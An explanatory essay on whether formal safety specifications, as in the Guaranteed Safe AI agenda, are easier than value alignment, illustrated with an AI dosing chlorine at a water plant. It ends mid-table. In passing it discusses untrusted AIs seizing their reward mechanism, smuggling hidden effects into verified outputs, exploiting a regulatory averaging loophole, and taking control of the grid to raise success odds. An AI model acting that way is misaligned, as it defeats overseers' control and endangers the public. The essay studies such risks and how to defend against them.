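# Whether Writing Safety Specifications Is Easier Than Aligning an AI's Values

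## What is being compared: a written safety specification and an AI's values

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. Control engineers routinely write them for robots, drones and medical devices. Some researchers now propose using them to make powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe. A separate procedure would check each of the AI's outputs against the specification, and only outputs that passed could take effect. The main alternative is value alignment, which means making an AI's own goals or dispositions agree with what people want. Ambitious value alignment means doing this so completely that people could trust the AI to act on its values in any situation.

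Researchers disagree about whether writing a safety specification is easier than aligning an AI's values. Proponents of specifications argue that a statement of what counts as safe is shorter than a statement of human values, especially if it only rules out catastrophes, and that people can inspect it in a way they can't inspect learned values. Critics reply that nobody can write down a requirement such as "cause no harmful side effects" without first stating what people value. Others think specifications help mainly in settings that have few relevant variables and whose behaviour people can predict or reliably bound.

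### Checking the output instead of trusting the AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, defined the family of proposals at issue. Under its Definition 3.1, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by three components. The world model describes the AI's environment mathematically, so that one can work out the effects of a given output. The safety specification specifies, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves or bounds how far the system satisfies the specification, given the world model.

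The definition adds a condition on each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as it gets more computing time. The world model must cover all future effects of the AI that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. It can leave out any effect that has no bearing on the specification.

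The specification places no condition on the AI itself, which may be a neural network that nobody understands and may have bad goals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda, describes the agenda's aim as high-security containment from which people can still extract useful work, and states that it does not try to change the AI's goals or intentions.

People who want to align an AI's values have to convey what they want and then make sure that the trained system has adopted it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the second step can fail even when the first succeeds, because a system that people reward for good behaviour may do best by seizing control of the reward mechanism. That failure matters much less if a verifier checks the AI's actions before they affect the world. People still have to convey what they want, which they do by writing the specification.

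### A range for chlorine

Take an AI that doses chlorine for a town's water supply. Chlorine controls microbes, and too much of it irritates the eyes, nose and stomach. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the maximum at 4.0 milligrams per litre in EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*. At the lower end, the federal rule for plants that draw on surface water, which eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection* reproduces as it stood in August 2026, forbids the level in water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 for more than four hours. An engineer could turn these two numbers into a specification:

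$$0.2 \le c_v(t) \le 4.0 \quad \text{for every tap } v \text{ and every time } t \text{ in the coming week,}$$

where $c_v(t)$ is the chlorine concentration in milligrams per litre. This is stricter than federal law, which sets its numerical minimum only where water enters the network and, further along, limits how often samples may show no detectable disinfectant.

The range fits into the formal version of the definition, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in an appendix. There the AI is a policy $\pi$, a rule that chooses an action based on the history of observations and actions. At the plant, it turns sensor readings into doses. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set because some things are hard to forecast. For instance, nobody has to predict when people will run their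 baths if the model includes every plausible pattern of demand and the guarantee holds for all of them. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. Here, that number could be the lowest probability, over all those patterns of demand, that every tap stays in range. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates the number, and the town might accept any controller that scores at least 0.999.

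Parts of this exist. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) evolved neural networks that read 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters and set the dose at five injection points every five minutes, over three simulated days. They evaluated the networks in simulation and proved nothing about them, so they built a controller but no verifier. Their world model was mostly a second neural network, trained to imitate a standard hydraulic simulator that ran too slowly. *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (2024) instead uses explicit equations for how chlorine moves with the water, spreads and reacts. Including the spreading changes the results significantly where water moves slowly, such as in dead-end pipes. A proof based on a model that leaves out spreading might therefore be valid and still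 be wrong about the chlorine level in houses at the end of those pipes.

### What a proof establishes

If the verifier returns a proof that the range holds, the reasoning is probably the most reliable part. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody needs to understand the proof or the AI that found it.

The world model is less reliable, and the paper gives a simple way to estimate by how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a property proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Three days at one step every five minutes is 864 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the lower bound is only about 42%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 86,000. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom *In response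 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, similarly notes that the guarantee for the Mars lander Perseverance covered the correct running of its onboard software but not the physical landing.

The specification gap is the difference between a formal safety property and what the people who wrote it meant by "safe". Neither a better proof nor a better world model will close it. Proponents want to add a runtime monitor, which compares sensor data with the model's predictions and hands control to a simple backup when they diverge. That is a sensible defence against a wrong model. But if the model is right and the specification is wrong, the data will match the predictions, and the monitor will let the plant keep running as its designers proved it would, even if that is unsafe.

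The chlorine rules contain a gap of this kind. Under the federal text in J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*, a plant complies if its average over any four consecutive quarters, which inspectors compute from monthly averages, is no more than 4.0 milligrams per litre. A plant that ran at 1 milligram per litre for eleven months and at 30 for one month would average about 3.4 and still comply. No sane operator would do this, which is presumably why the clause works well enough. An AI that searched hard for cheap dosing schedules, with the clause as its only constraint, would have no reason to avoid this one.

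A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, as chlorine in the pipes stands in for protection from infection. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law), and they conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is a strong planner. The harder a system searches for outcomes that score well, the smaller the mismatch between proxy and harm it can find. In Monsia and colleagues' study, the controllers optimised cost, evenness, smoothness and staying within bounds. They did not optimise infection risk, because contamination events are random and the researchers could not calculate the risk deterministically at each step. The researchers assessed infection risk at the end instead. That was reasonable in a research project,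 but it left protection from infection, the main purpose of the chlorine, out of the target.

An untrusted AI can also choose freely among all the outputs that pass. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the possibility that an AI could smuggle hidden effects into a verified solution, and proposes requiring a further proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to a single bit. This would work where such a proof is possible, but countless dosing schedules keep chlorine between 0.2 and 4.0. To leave only one, the engineers would have to add a rule for choosing among them, and they would then be specifying what they want as well as what they forbid. The post's fallback is to limit how much information the AI's choice can carry, which is a weaker requirement and gives less protection.

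### From no specification to everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a specification on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it were implemented successfully. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the water plant.

| Level | What serves as the specification | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The AI doses chlorine and nobody has written down a limit |
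| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Engineers look over the planned doses and vote |
| 2 | Text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Keep the water safe", with a language model as the judge |
| 3 | A hand-written formal statement of a limited property that is fairly easy to formalise | Chlorine between 0.2 and 4.0 at every tap |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts (learned predicates) | "No resident falls ill", where a trained network decides who counts as ill |
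| 5 | A formal statement built from parts that an AI wrote and people audited | Several hundred contaminant limits, which an AI drafts and chemists check |
| 6 | A hand-written formal statement of comprehensive safety properties, which takes substantial effort | A formal account of every way in which the plant could injure someone |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything that people might want, in all contexts | All of the above, and whatever else the town wants from its water, its money and its future |

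Level 3 is where specification-writing is already routine, for example in proving that a robot will not collide with anything. Level 7 is human values in full, written down. So "a safety specification" and "what people value" are the two ends of one scale, and much of the dispute is really about how far up the scale one has to go before a powerful AI is safe. It is easy to slide between levels here. Success with collision avoidance is evidence about level 3, while the AI systems that most worry the paper's authors work in open-ended settings, where they say that specifications become increasingly difficult to create. Their own example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice turns out to be harmful depends on all sorts of facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model behind it, and "harm" has disputed edge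 cases even then. (An appendix to the paper sketches a causal definition of harm, which the authors call a starting point.)

The scale measures how much of what people want is in the specification, but not whether that content is written down or learned by the AI. Value alignment differs from a level-3 specification in both respects. A developer can train an AI on examples of good conduct and, with luck, get decent dispositions without anybody having written a level-7 specification. The difficulty of writing one therefore does not show that value alignment is equally difficult. Proponents answer that most approaches to AI safety face the same problem, because they need a formal specification anyway, or at least a formal account of what the AI should optimise. That seems right, but it shows only that specifications are no worse than the alternatives, and the claim at issue is that they are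 easier.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean at least four things.

"Easier" can mean shorter to state. The chlorine range fits on one line, unlike any statement of human values. But comparing lengths is only informative in a language that a verifier can use, since "the plant harms nobody" is just four words of English but a verifier can't use it in that form.

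"Easier" can mean easier for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and outsiders can audit a concrete specification and object to its assumptions, while a learned reward model (a neural network trained to score outcomes as people would) is typically not interpretable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* draws the same contrast with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, because it is unclear how those principles translate into behaviour. The post concedes that being explicit does not by itself overcome the specification gap. A specification can also be long and still be checkable. The drinking-water rules run to many pages, but a chemist can check them clause by clause.

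Or it can mean that it is easier to make a system satisfy the specification. This is the least obvious advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees take a great deal of specialist labour even for relatively simple properties of software, though they expect AI to take over much of that work. But they also require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that at some point it has no reason to keep optimising. An open-ended instruction to make people's lives better has no such point. Some specifications are too easy to satisfy. For example, a plant that pumps no water never exceeds 4.0 at any tap. Engineers therefore have to specify the system's goal separately and task the AI with reaching it while avoiding the forbidden states.

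Finally, "easier" can mean that mistakes take less work to correct. Missouri requires at least 0.5 milligrams per litre where water enters the network, according to the Missouri Department of Natural Resources' *Water Protection Program fact sheet*. An engineer who moved the system there could add that minimum to the specification and run the verifier again. If the current controller failed, she would need a new one, but she could keep the world model and the rest of the specification, which is why proponents expect the work per AI system to fall. There is no comparably simple way to change a disposition that training has spread across a neural network. This advantage assumes that somebody notices the error in time to fix it.

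### What "the plant harms nobody" would add

Suppose the town council finds the range too narrow and asks for a specification on which the plant harms nobody. The first additions are more numbers. Chlorination leaves by-products that raise the risk of cancer, and EPA limits two groups of them to 0.080 and 0.060 milligrams per litre. Lead dissolves out of household plumbing, and regulators require action at 0.015 milligrams per litre. These additions stay at level 3, but the world model now has to include the chemistry of the by-products and the pipes in people's homes. EPA sets no limit for *Legionella*, which multiplies in heating systems, and relies on its belief that plants which remove *Giardia* and viruses will control it too.

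Other additions are harder to foresee. For unfiltered supplies, the federal rule offers automatic shut-off when chlorine falls below 0.2 as one option, except where the state finds that a shut-off would create an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with fire protection (eCFR). A designer who thinks only about drinking water would probably treat closing the valve as the safe response. The upper limit also has an exception. The regulation reproduced in EPA (2015) lets operators raise chlorine above the maximum "to a level and for a time necessary to protect public health". The strict range in the formula above forbids this. It looks like a conservative specification, one that forbids more than is harmful so that nothing harmful gets through, but in an outbreak it could block the treatment that people need. If the engineers add the exception, they have to define "necessary to protect public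 health", which they can't do with a range of concentrations.

The council's requirement runs into a trade-off, because adding more chlorine lowers the risk of infection but creates more by-products. EPA's health goal for two of the by-products is zero, but the enforceable limit for the group that contains them is 0.080 milligrams per liter, because the agency sets limits as close to its goals as is feasible, taking cost into account. Read literally, "harms nobody" would fail plants that meet every federal limit. For any plant to pass, somebody has to decide how much cancer risk to accept in return for protection from infection, and how much money to spend. Regulators have already made that decision for drinking water and published the limits, so the AI and the verifier need only those numbers. No such limits exist for most of what a general-purpose AI could do.

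## Whether ruling out catastrophe takes less description than stating what people want

Proponents of safety specifications plan to proceed before regulators have set limits for everything a general-purpose AI could do. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes that people specify only the absence of a catastrophe and maybe a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. He presents this as a partial solution. He thinks it would give people time to work on aligning AI with what they would want if they thought it through, which he expects to be harder than preventing extinction.

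The argument for the smaller target makes four claims:

- Safety requires a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. It doesn't require a ranking of all outcomes from best to worst.
- People may draw the boundary conservatively, so that it forbids some harmless outcomes along with all the harmful ones.
- Some conservative boundary is much shorter to write down than a statement of what people want.
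- An AI can still do enough useful work inside that boundary.

If all four claims are true, people could use a powerful AI safely without first stating their values. Much depends on the claim about useful work.

### Boundaries and rankings

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the difference between setting a boundary and ranking outcomes. She writes that the specifications she has in mind mark which parts of the state space are okay to enter in a given context, which is more conservative than specifying human preferences wholesale.

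A boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes contains less information than a ranking of them. Picking out one ranking of 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,500 bits, because there are $1000!$ possible rankings. Sorting the same outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable takes only 1,000 bits, because there are $2^{1000}$ ways to do it. Choosing a cut-off turns a ranking into a boundary, but the boundary isn't enough to recover the ranking.

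This saving is less impressive than it looks, because a thousand bits is one yes or no for each outcome, and a real AI's actions have far too many outcomes for anyone to label one by one. A boundary has a short description only if it follows a pattern, such as "chlorine between two numbers". So the argument works only if people can move the boundary inwards until a simple one fits.

Conservative specifications provide that freedom. One that Dalrymple and colleagues mention requires the AI to have no incentive to influence or learn about any part of the external world. This specification is short and would presumably prevent many disasters, but an AI that satisfied it would have no reason to dose the water. The shortest conservative specification forbids everything. Asking how short a safe specification can be therefore makes little sense without also fixing how much useful work it has to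 allow.

Dalrymple writes that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify and will take a lot of effort. He expects the difficulty to be connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI could act. Human-level AI systems would do much of that work by formalising scientific models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics. People could then write specifications in ordinary high-level terms, which the models would connect to the underlying physics.

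On this view, the full description could be very long, but most of it would be science, which people can test and is less contested than ethics. That seems right for a requirement like "most people in the town are still alive next year", which can be defined mostly in biological terms. It seems less right for outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, because people can't determine scientifically whether that counts as a catastrophe.

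### What a simpler boundary costs at the water plant

Suppose the town has two pumps that add chlorine. One doses the water as it leaves the plant, and the other boosts it halfway along the main. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that half of the chlorine decays before the water reaches the booster, and that half of what is then in the water decays before the last tap. If the plant doses $a$ milligrams per litre and the booster adds $b$, every tap stays between 0.2 and 4.0 exactly when

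$$0.4 \le a \le 4.0 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.4 \le \tfrac{a}{2} + b \le 4.0.$$

If both pumps move in steps of 0.2, this region contains 288 pairs of doses.

The engineers might prefer to give each pump its own range: 0.4 to 4.0 at the plant and 0.2 to 2.0 at the booster. No combination of doses within those ranges breaks a limit, so the booster's operator never needs to know what the plant is doing. These ranges allow 190 pairs of doses, and no other choice of separate ranges covers more of the safe region. But this simpler specification still forbids 98 harmless pairs, about a third of all the harmless ones.

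Some of those pairs would be useful. After a burst in the far half of the main, operators might want to add 3.0 at the booster and keep the plant's dose low. This would keep every tap within the limits, but the separate ranges rule it out. They also rule out switching the booster off, even though that is safe whenever the plant's dose is between 0.8 and 4.0.

Losing a third is probably tolerable. But the loss can grow quickly with the number of variables. Ignore decay and the lower limit, and let $n$ pumps feed one pipe, so that their doses must not add up to more than 4.0. The best separate limits are then $4.0/n$ for each pump, and the share of safe combinations that they permit is

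$$\frac{n!}{n^n}.$$

Separate limits on each pump can allow at most half of the safe dose combinations for two pumps, about 4% for five, the number of injection points in Monsia and colleagues' network, and about 0.04% for ten. Nobody would use separate limits in this case, because a limit on the total dose is just as short. The problem arises when safety depends on a combination of many variables that no short rule describes.

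A proponent could reasonably answer that the town needs only one safe combination of doses that works, so a specification could forbid 99.9% of harmless actions without losing much usefulness. Ammann accepts a loss of this sort in DNA screening, where a conservative test for viruses would also block some helpful gene therapies. The loss becomes serious if the plans people need most are mainly ones the specification forbids, as with the high booster dose after a burst.

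### Reaching a goal without entering a forbidden region

Ammann suggests combining the boundary with a separate goal in a reach-avoid problem, in which a system has to reach a goal set $G$ by a deadline $T$ without ever entering a forbidden set $F$ on the way. If $x_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, a run succeeds when

$$x_t \in G \text{ for some } t \le T, \quad \text{and} \quad x_s \notin F \text{ for every } s \le t.$$

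Where the outcome is uncertain, people can require that this hold with at least some probability under every forecast that the world model allows.

Suppose engineers have just repaired the main, and half the town's pipes hold water without chlorine. The goal set is every state in which all taps have a chlorine level of at least 0.2, the forbidden set is every state in which some tap has more than 4.0, and the deadline is 12 hours. Leaving the pumps off avoids the forbidden set but fails because it never reaches the goal. Nobody has to rank the plans that succeed, since one that takes three hours and one that takes eleven both pass.

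The engineers did have to rewrite the specification, though. In normal running, a tap below 0.2 is a violation. After the repair, some taps are already below 0.2, so the engineers have to move the lower limit from the forbidden set to the goal set. This is why Ammann calls the boundary inherently context-specific. Each boundary can be short, but the full description gets longer because somebody has to write one for each kind of situation or find a rule that covers them all.

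The two sets also leave out anything the engineers didn't think of. For example, a plan that uses up the town's whole stock of chlorine in one night passes the test unless the engineers have added the stock to one of the sets.

### Giving the AI a point at which to stop

Dalrymple's list describes how to relieve optimisation pressure by writing a specification that a system can satisfy completely. The performance measure should have upper and lower bounds, or simply record whether a catastrophe occurred. It should cover the whole course of events, including the AI's actions, because a measure of only the final state would let the ends justify the means. The AI should also get no credit for raising the probability of success above some reasonable level, such as 98%.

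He caps the probability because in an uncertain world an AI can always make success a bit more likely by gaining power. Suppose one plan for the water plant follows normal procedure and keeps the taps in range with probability 98.5%, while another first takes control of the electricity grid and the chemical supplier and succeeds with probability 99.9%. The takeover would score higher without a cap, but a cap at 98% gives both plans the same score.

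But if the two plans score the same, the AI has no reason to avoid the takeover either, because the cap removes the incentive for a takeover without forbidding one. Dalrymple writes that the easiest plan to find might involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking, so he adds a penalty for departing from what would have happened if no powerful AI had acted. Somebody has to choose a baseline to compute that penalty.

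The right level for the cap also depends on the stakes. If the plant ran on weekly plans that each just met 98%, and the weeks were independent, the chance of a full year without a violation would be $0.98^{52}$, or about 35%. A town could tolerate that if the violations were small excursions in chlorine. For catastrophes, Dalrymple has mentioned a threshold of one per millennium, which would require each weekly plan to succeed about 99.998% of the time. A plan that has to be so reliable in an uncertain world has much less slack, and some of the ways to achieve that reliability probably involve taking control of things. So a cap would relieve optimisation pressure most for low-stakes tasks and least for preventing catastrophe.

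Dalrymple would also give the AI a shutdown timer, so that it runs for a limited period, after which people decide whether to renew it. If that period is a week, the system has less reason to seize power, because it would have to benefit within the week. But a guarantee for one week places no condition on the next, so the controller could end the week with chlorine at exactly 0.2 at every tap and none left in the tanks.

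### Checking only that a backup can recover

The simplex design, which engineers already use for aircraft and robots, deals with part of this problem. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simpler backup before it is too late to avoid a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

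Normally, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. At the water plant their method would work like this:

1. The AI outputs the next dose.
2. A backup planner extends that dose into a full schedule, which ends in a dose the plant could repeat forever.
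3. A checker tests whether the whole schedule stays within the limits under every disturbance that the world model allows.
4. If it does, the plant applies the dose and stores the rest of the schedule. If it doesn't, the plant discards the new schedule and takes the next dose from the one it stored before.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The plant starts with a safe schedule and replaces it only with another safe one, so at every step it has a safe way to continue. Neither the AI nor the backup planner has to be trustworthy. If the world model included the tanks, the dose that emptied them on Sunday night would fail the check, because no safe schedule could follow it.

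Mehmood and colleagues tried the method on groups of simulated F-16s steered by neural networks. When the networks had direct control, two aircraft collided. With the checker in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like manoeuvre and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Ammann concludes from this design that the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead while the AI is in control, which makes proofs much more tractable. That seems right, at least where engineers already know which states the backup can recover from. She also concludes that people don't necessarily need to specify a holistic notion of safety, because the verifier only checks whether the backup can still recover the system.

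This argument is less convincing, because the backup has to keep the system within some set of acceptable states or return it there, and somebody has to define that set. For the F-16s, the definition was a minimum distance between aircraft. The design mostly reduces the work of the proof and leaves the specification as long as it was. It can save some specification work if the backup only has to meet a smaller specification than the main system. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a core set of rules still applies once the car is outside the situations its designers planned for.

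The design also needs a backup that works. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest landing site, and fast aircraft could circle without crossing each other's paths until people intervene. Stopping works for a car because a stationary car is fairly safe, but a water plant with its valve closed is not always safe. An AI that publishes research or trades on markets may have no way to undo its actions. For example, nobody can recall a pathogen design once other people have copied it.

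Mehmood and colleagues point out that a checker could trivially achieve safety by rejecting every new schedule. So they prove a second theorem about when the AI keeps control throughout. It requires that every command from the AI be recoverable, that the backup planner find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and that the checker accept every safe schedule. A real planner and checker will not fully meet the last two conditions, so the system will override some harmless actions.

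### Specifications that permit too little

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic told Dalrymple that he had seen no plausible case that a specification could be both sufficient for safety and achievable. He argued that if an AI has to act conservatively enough to satisfy a range of candidate safety specifications, it will probably either do nothing or keep the world locked into whatever path the specifications count as least harmful.

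The first kind of paralysis could easily happen at the water plant. In a town with only one pump, water at the nearest tap may contain at most 4.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre and water at the farthest needs at least 0.2, so a workable dose exists only if at least 5% of the chlorine survives the journey. If the engineers can't rule out a hot week with little flow in which only 3% survives, a cautious world model has to include that week. No dose then meets both limits, so the verifier rejects every controller, even though the existing one might work well in almost every week.

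Ammann answers worries about the world model by saying that it doesn't have to be exact. It can include things that couldn't happen, as long as it includes everything that could. But the forecast "chlorine will be somewhere between 0 and 100" is also true, and it is useless for approving a dose. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was one of the critiques she was answering, replied under her post that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative. He added that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. His scepticism seems too strong for aircraft that only need to keep their distance from each other, but much more plausible for an AI that deals with the whole economy.

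Dalrymple concedes that his approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing, which he regards as a fairly benign failure. In a reply under his list, he considers what happens if the verifier can only compute a loose bound on the risk. The AI's proposal would then never leave the box, making the result "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly runs out of control.

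This is an advantage over methods whose failures nobody notices until it is too late, but it assumes that people accept the verifier's refusal. A company whose verifier rejected every profitable plan would be tempted to loosen the specification, and a less careful competitor might have no verifier. Dalrymple lists the competitor as a separate problem and proposes to address it with a global limit on computing power.

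He also argued that some valuable and ambitious tasks avoid paralysis. His example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks people could probably specify this. The example is good because the task has a clear end and the script removes most of the ways a robot could influence anyone. The engineers would still have to decide which animals count, because a rule that protected every animal, including ants, would stop the work.

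Dalrymple granted that tasks like this are not enough to end the acute risk period, when somebody could still build a dangerous AI. That is a large concession, since his proposal was supposed to give humanity more time. Another drawback is that the script rules out any help that nobody planned for. The critic thought that no system could both help in ways people never considered and be unable to do harm.

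On the worry about a locked-in world, Dalrymple replied that a suitable objective would penalise it. The idea is to take the outcomes that would be likely without the AI, discard the ones in which the goal isn't met, and ask the AI to stay as close as possible to what remains. As a formula, the AI minimises

$$D\big(P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{plan}) \,\big\|\, P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{goal met})\big),$$

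where $D$ measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose that without the AI there are four equally likely futures: prosperity, stagnation, a dictatorship and a catastrophe. The specification rules out only the catastrophe, so the target gives the other three a probability of one third each. The table compares three plans, with $D$ measured in bits.

| Plan | Prosperity | Stagnation | Dictatorship | Catastrophe | $D$ |
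|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent only the catastrophe | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock in stagnation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Prevent the catastrophe and the dictatorship | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Dalrymple is right that the objective counts against locking in stagnation, but it also counts against preventing the dictatorship, and the plan with the best score leaves a one-in-three chance of dictatorship. The critic made this point more generally, calling the penalty a two-edged sword because the specification won't capture everything people care about, and they want many of the facts it omits to be very likely. He also doubted that a threshold of one catastrophe per millennium would help much, since most of the ways to stay below it might still be highly undesirable. Dalrymple could add dictatorship to the list of catastrophes, and most people would probably agree, but he would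 also have to add every other future that people would hate to live in.

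## Specifying "no harmful side effects"

A designer could require an AI to change only what its task requires it to change. Any other change the AI makes is a side effect. A formal rule against harmful side effects might cover broken vases, burst water mains and perhaps even dictatorships, without anyone having to list every future that people would hate. Researchers have been trying to write such a rule since at least 1994.

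### Conditions that a person has to list

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a planning program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

They proposed two primitives. Under "dont-disturb", the agent must never make a given condition false. Under "restore", it may make the condition false for a while but has to make it true again by the time it finishes. Let $W_0$ describe the world when the agent receives its order, $W_j$ the world after its $j$-th action, and $W_n$ the world at the end. Let $C$ be the condition, $\theta$ the particular objects it applies to (one file, say) and $G$ the goal. A plan satisfies the two constraints when

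$$\textbf{dont-disturb}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \text{ for every } j,$$

$$\textbf{restore}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta,$$

where $\models$ means "implies". A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's order, and the order takes priority over a restore constraint. So the agent refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete files without a backup, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the order can't be carried out otherwise.

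These constraints are easier to enforce than to specify. Each time the planner considers an action, it checks the action's effects against the conditions. If deleting a file would violate the condition about backups, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for a different action. The time for each check grows only in proportion to the number of effects times the length of the condition.

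Writing the conditions is harder. A condition that protects backups doesn't protect the user's calendar. Someone also has to decide which conditions concern safety and which concern tidiness. The strict ranking leaves no room for trade-offs, since a dont-disturb constraint on one nearly worthless file would block even an urgent order. Weld and Etzioni accepted the strict ranking because the alternative they considered, a utility function over states of the world, made planning much harder. They left open how to handle trade-offs and how much harm an agent may do to achieve a goal.

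### Penalising lost options

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem for systems that learn by maximising a reward. It warns that an objective about one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task (passage quoted in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2019). For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

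Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to give the robot a reason without listing vases. They subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ measures how far the resulting state deviates from the designer's baseline state $s'_{t+1}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize a deviation. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, because a large enough reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

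One simple measure of deviation is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so the penalty is the same for one vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be the highest probability with which an agent in state $x$ can ever get to state $y$. If the world has $M$ possible states, the deviation of the agent's state $x$ from a baseline $b$ is

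$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all $M$ states.

A discounted version of $R$ also counts how long the agent would need to get there.

Turner and colleagues built on this with attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies $N$ auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did nothing but pursue that reward. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

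$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \rvert}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it, even if that goal isn't in the auxiliary set.

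### One vase on a six-square grid

A small example shows how both penalties work. A robot has to get from A to B on this grid:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | V (vase) | B (goal) |
| D | E | F |

The robot moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and breaks the vase if it enters V. The route through V takes two moves, and the detour through D, E and F takes four. A state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. The robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. Suppose also that the robot can keep moving after it reaches B, and that each move is compared with standing still.

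The robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is whole, but only 6 after it breaks. Relative reachability therefore assigns the move into V a penalty of $5/11$, or about 0.45, and assigns no penalty to any other move.

For attainable utility preservation, take two auxiliary rewards. One pays 1 at every step at which the vase is whole, and the other pays 1 at every step that the robot spends on B. Let each step count 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that 1 per step forever is worth 10. At A, the values of $Q_i$ are:

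| Auxiliary reward | Stand still | Move into V | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase is whole | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Robot is on B | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.81 |

The differences add up to 9.81 and the values for standing still add up to 17.29. Dividing the first sum by the second gives this move a penalty of 0.57, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Doing the same for every move gives the totals for both routes. The last column leaves out the auxiliary reward for a whole vase.

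| Route | Moves | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, both rewards | Attainable utility, only "robot is on B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
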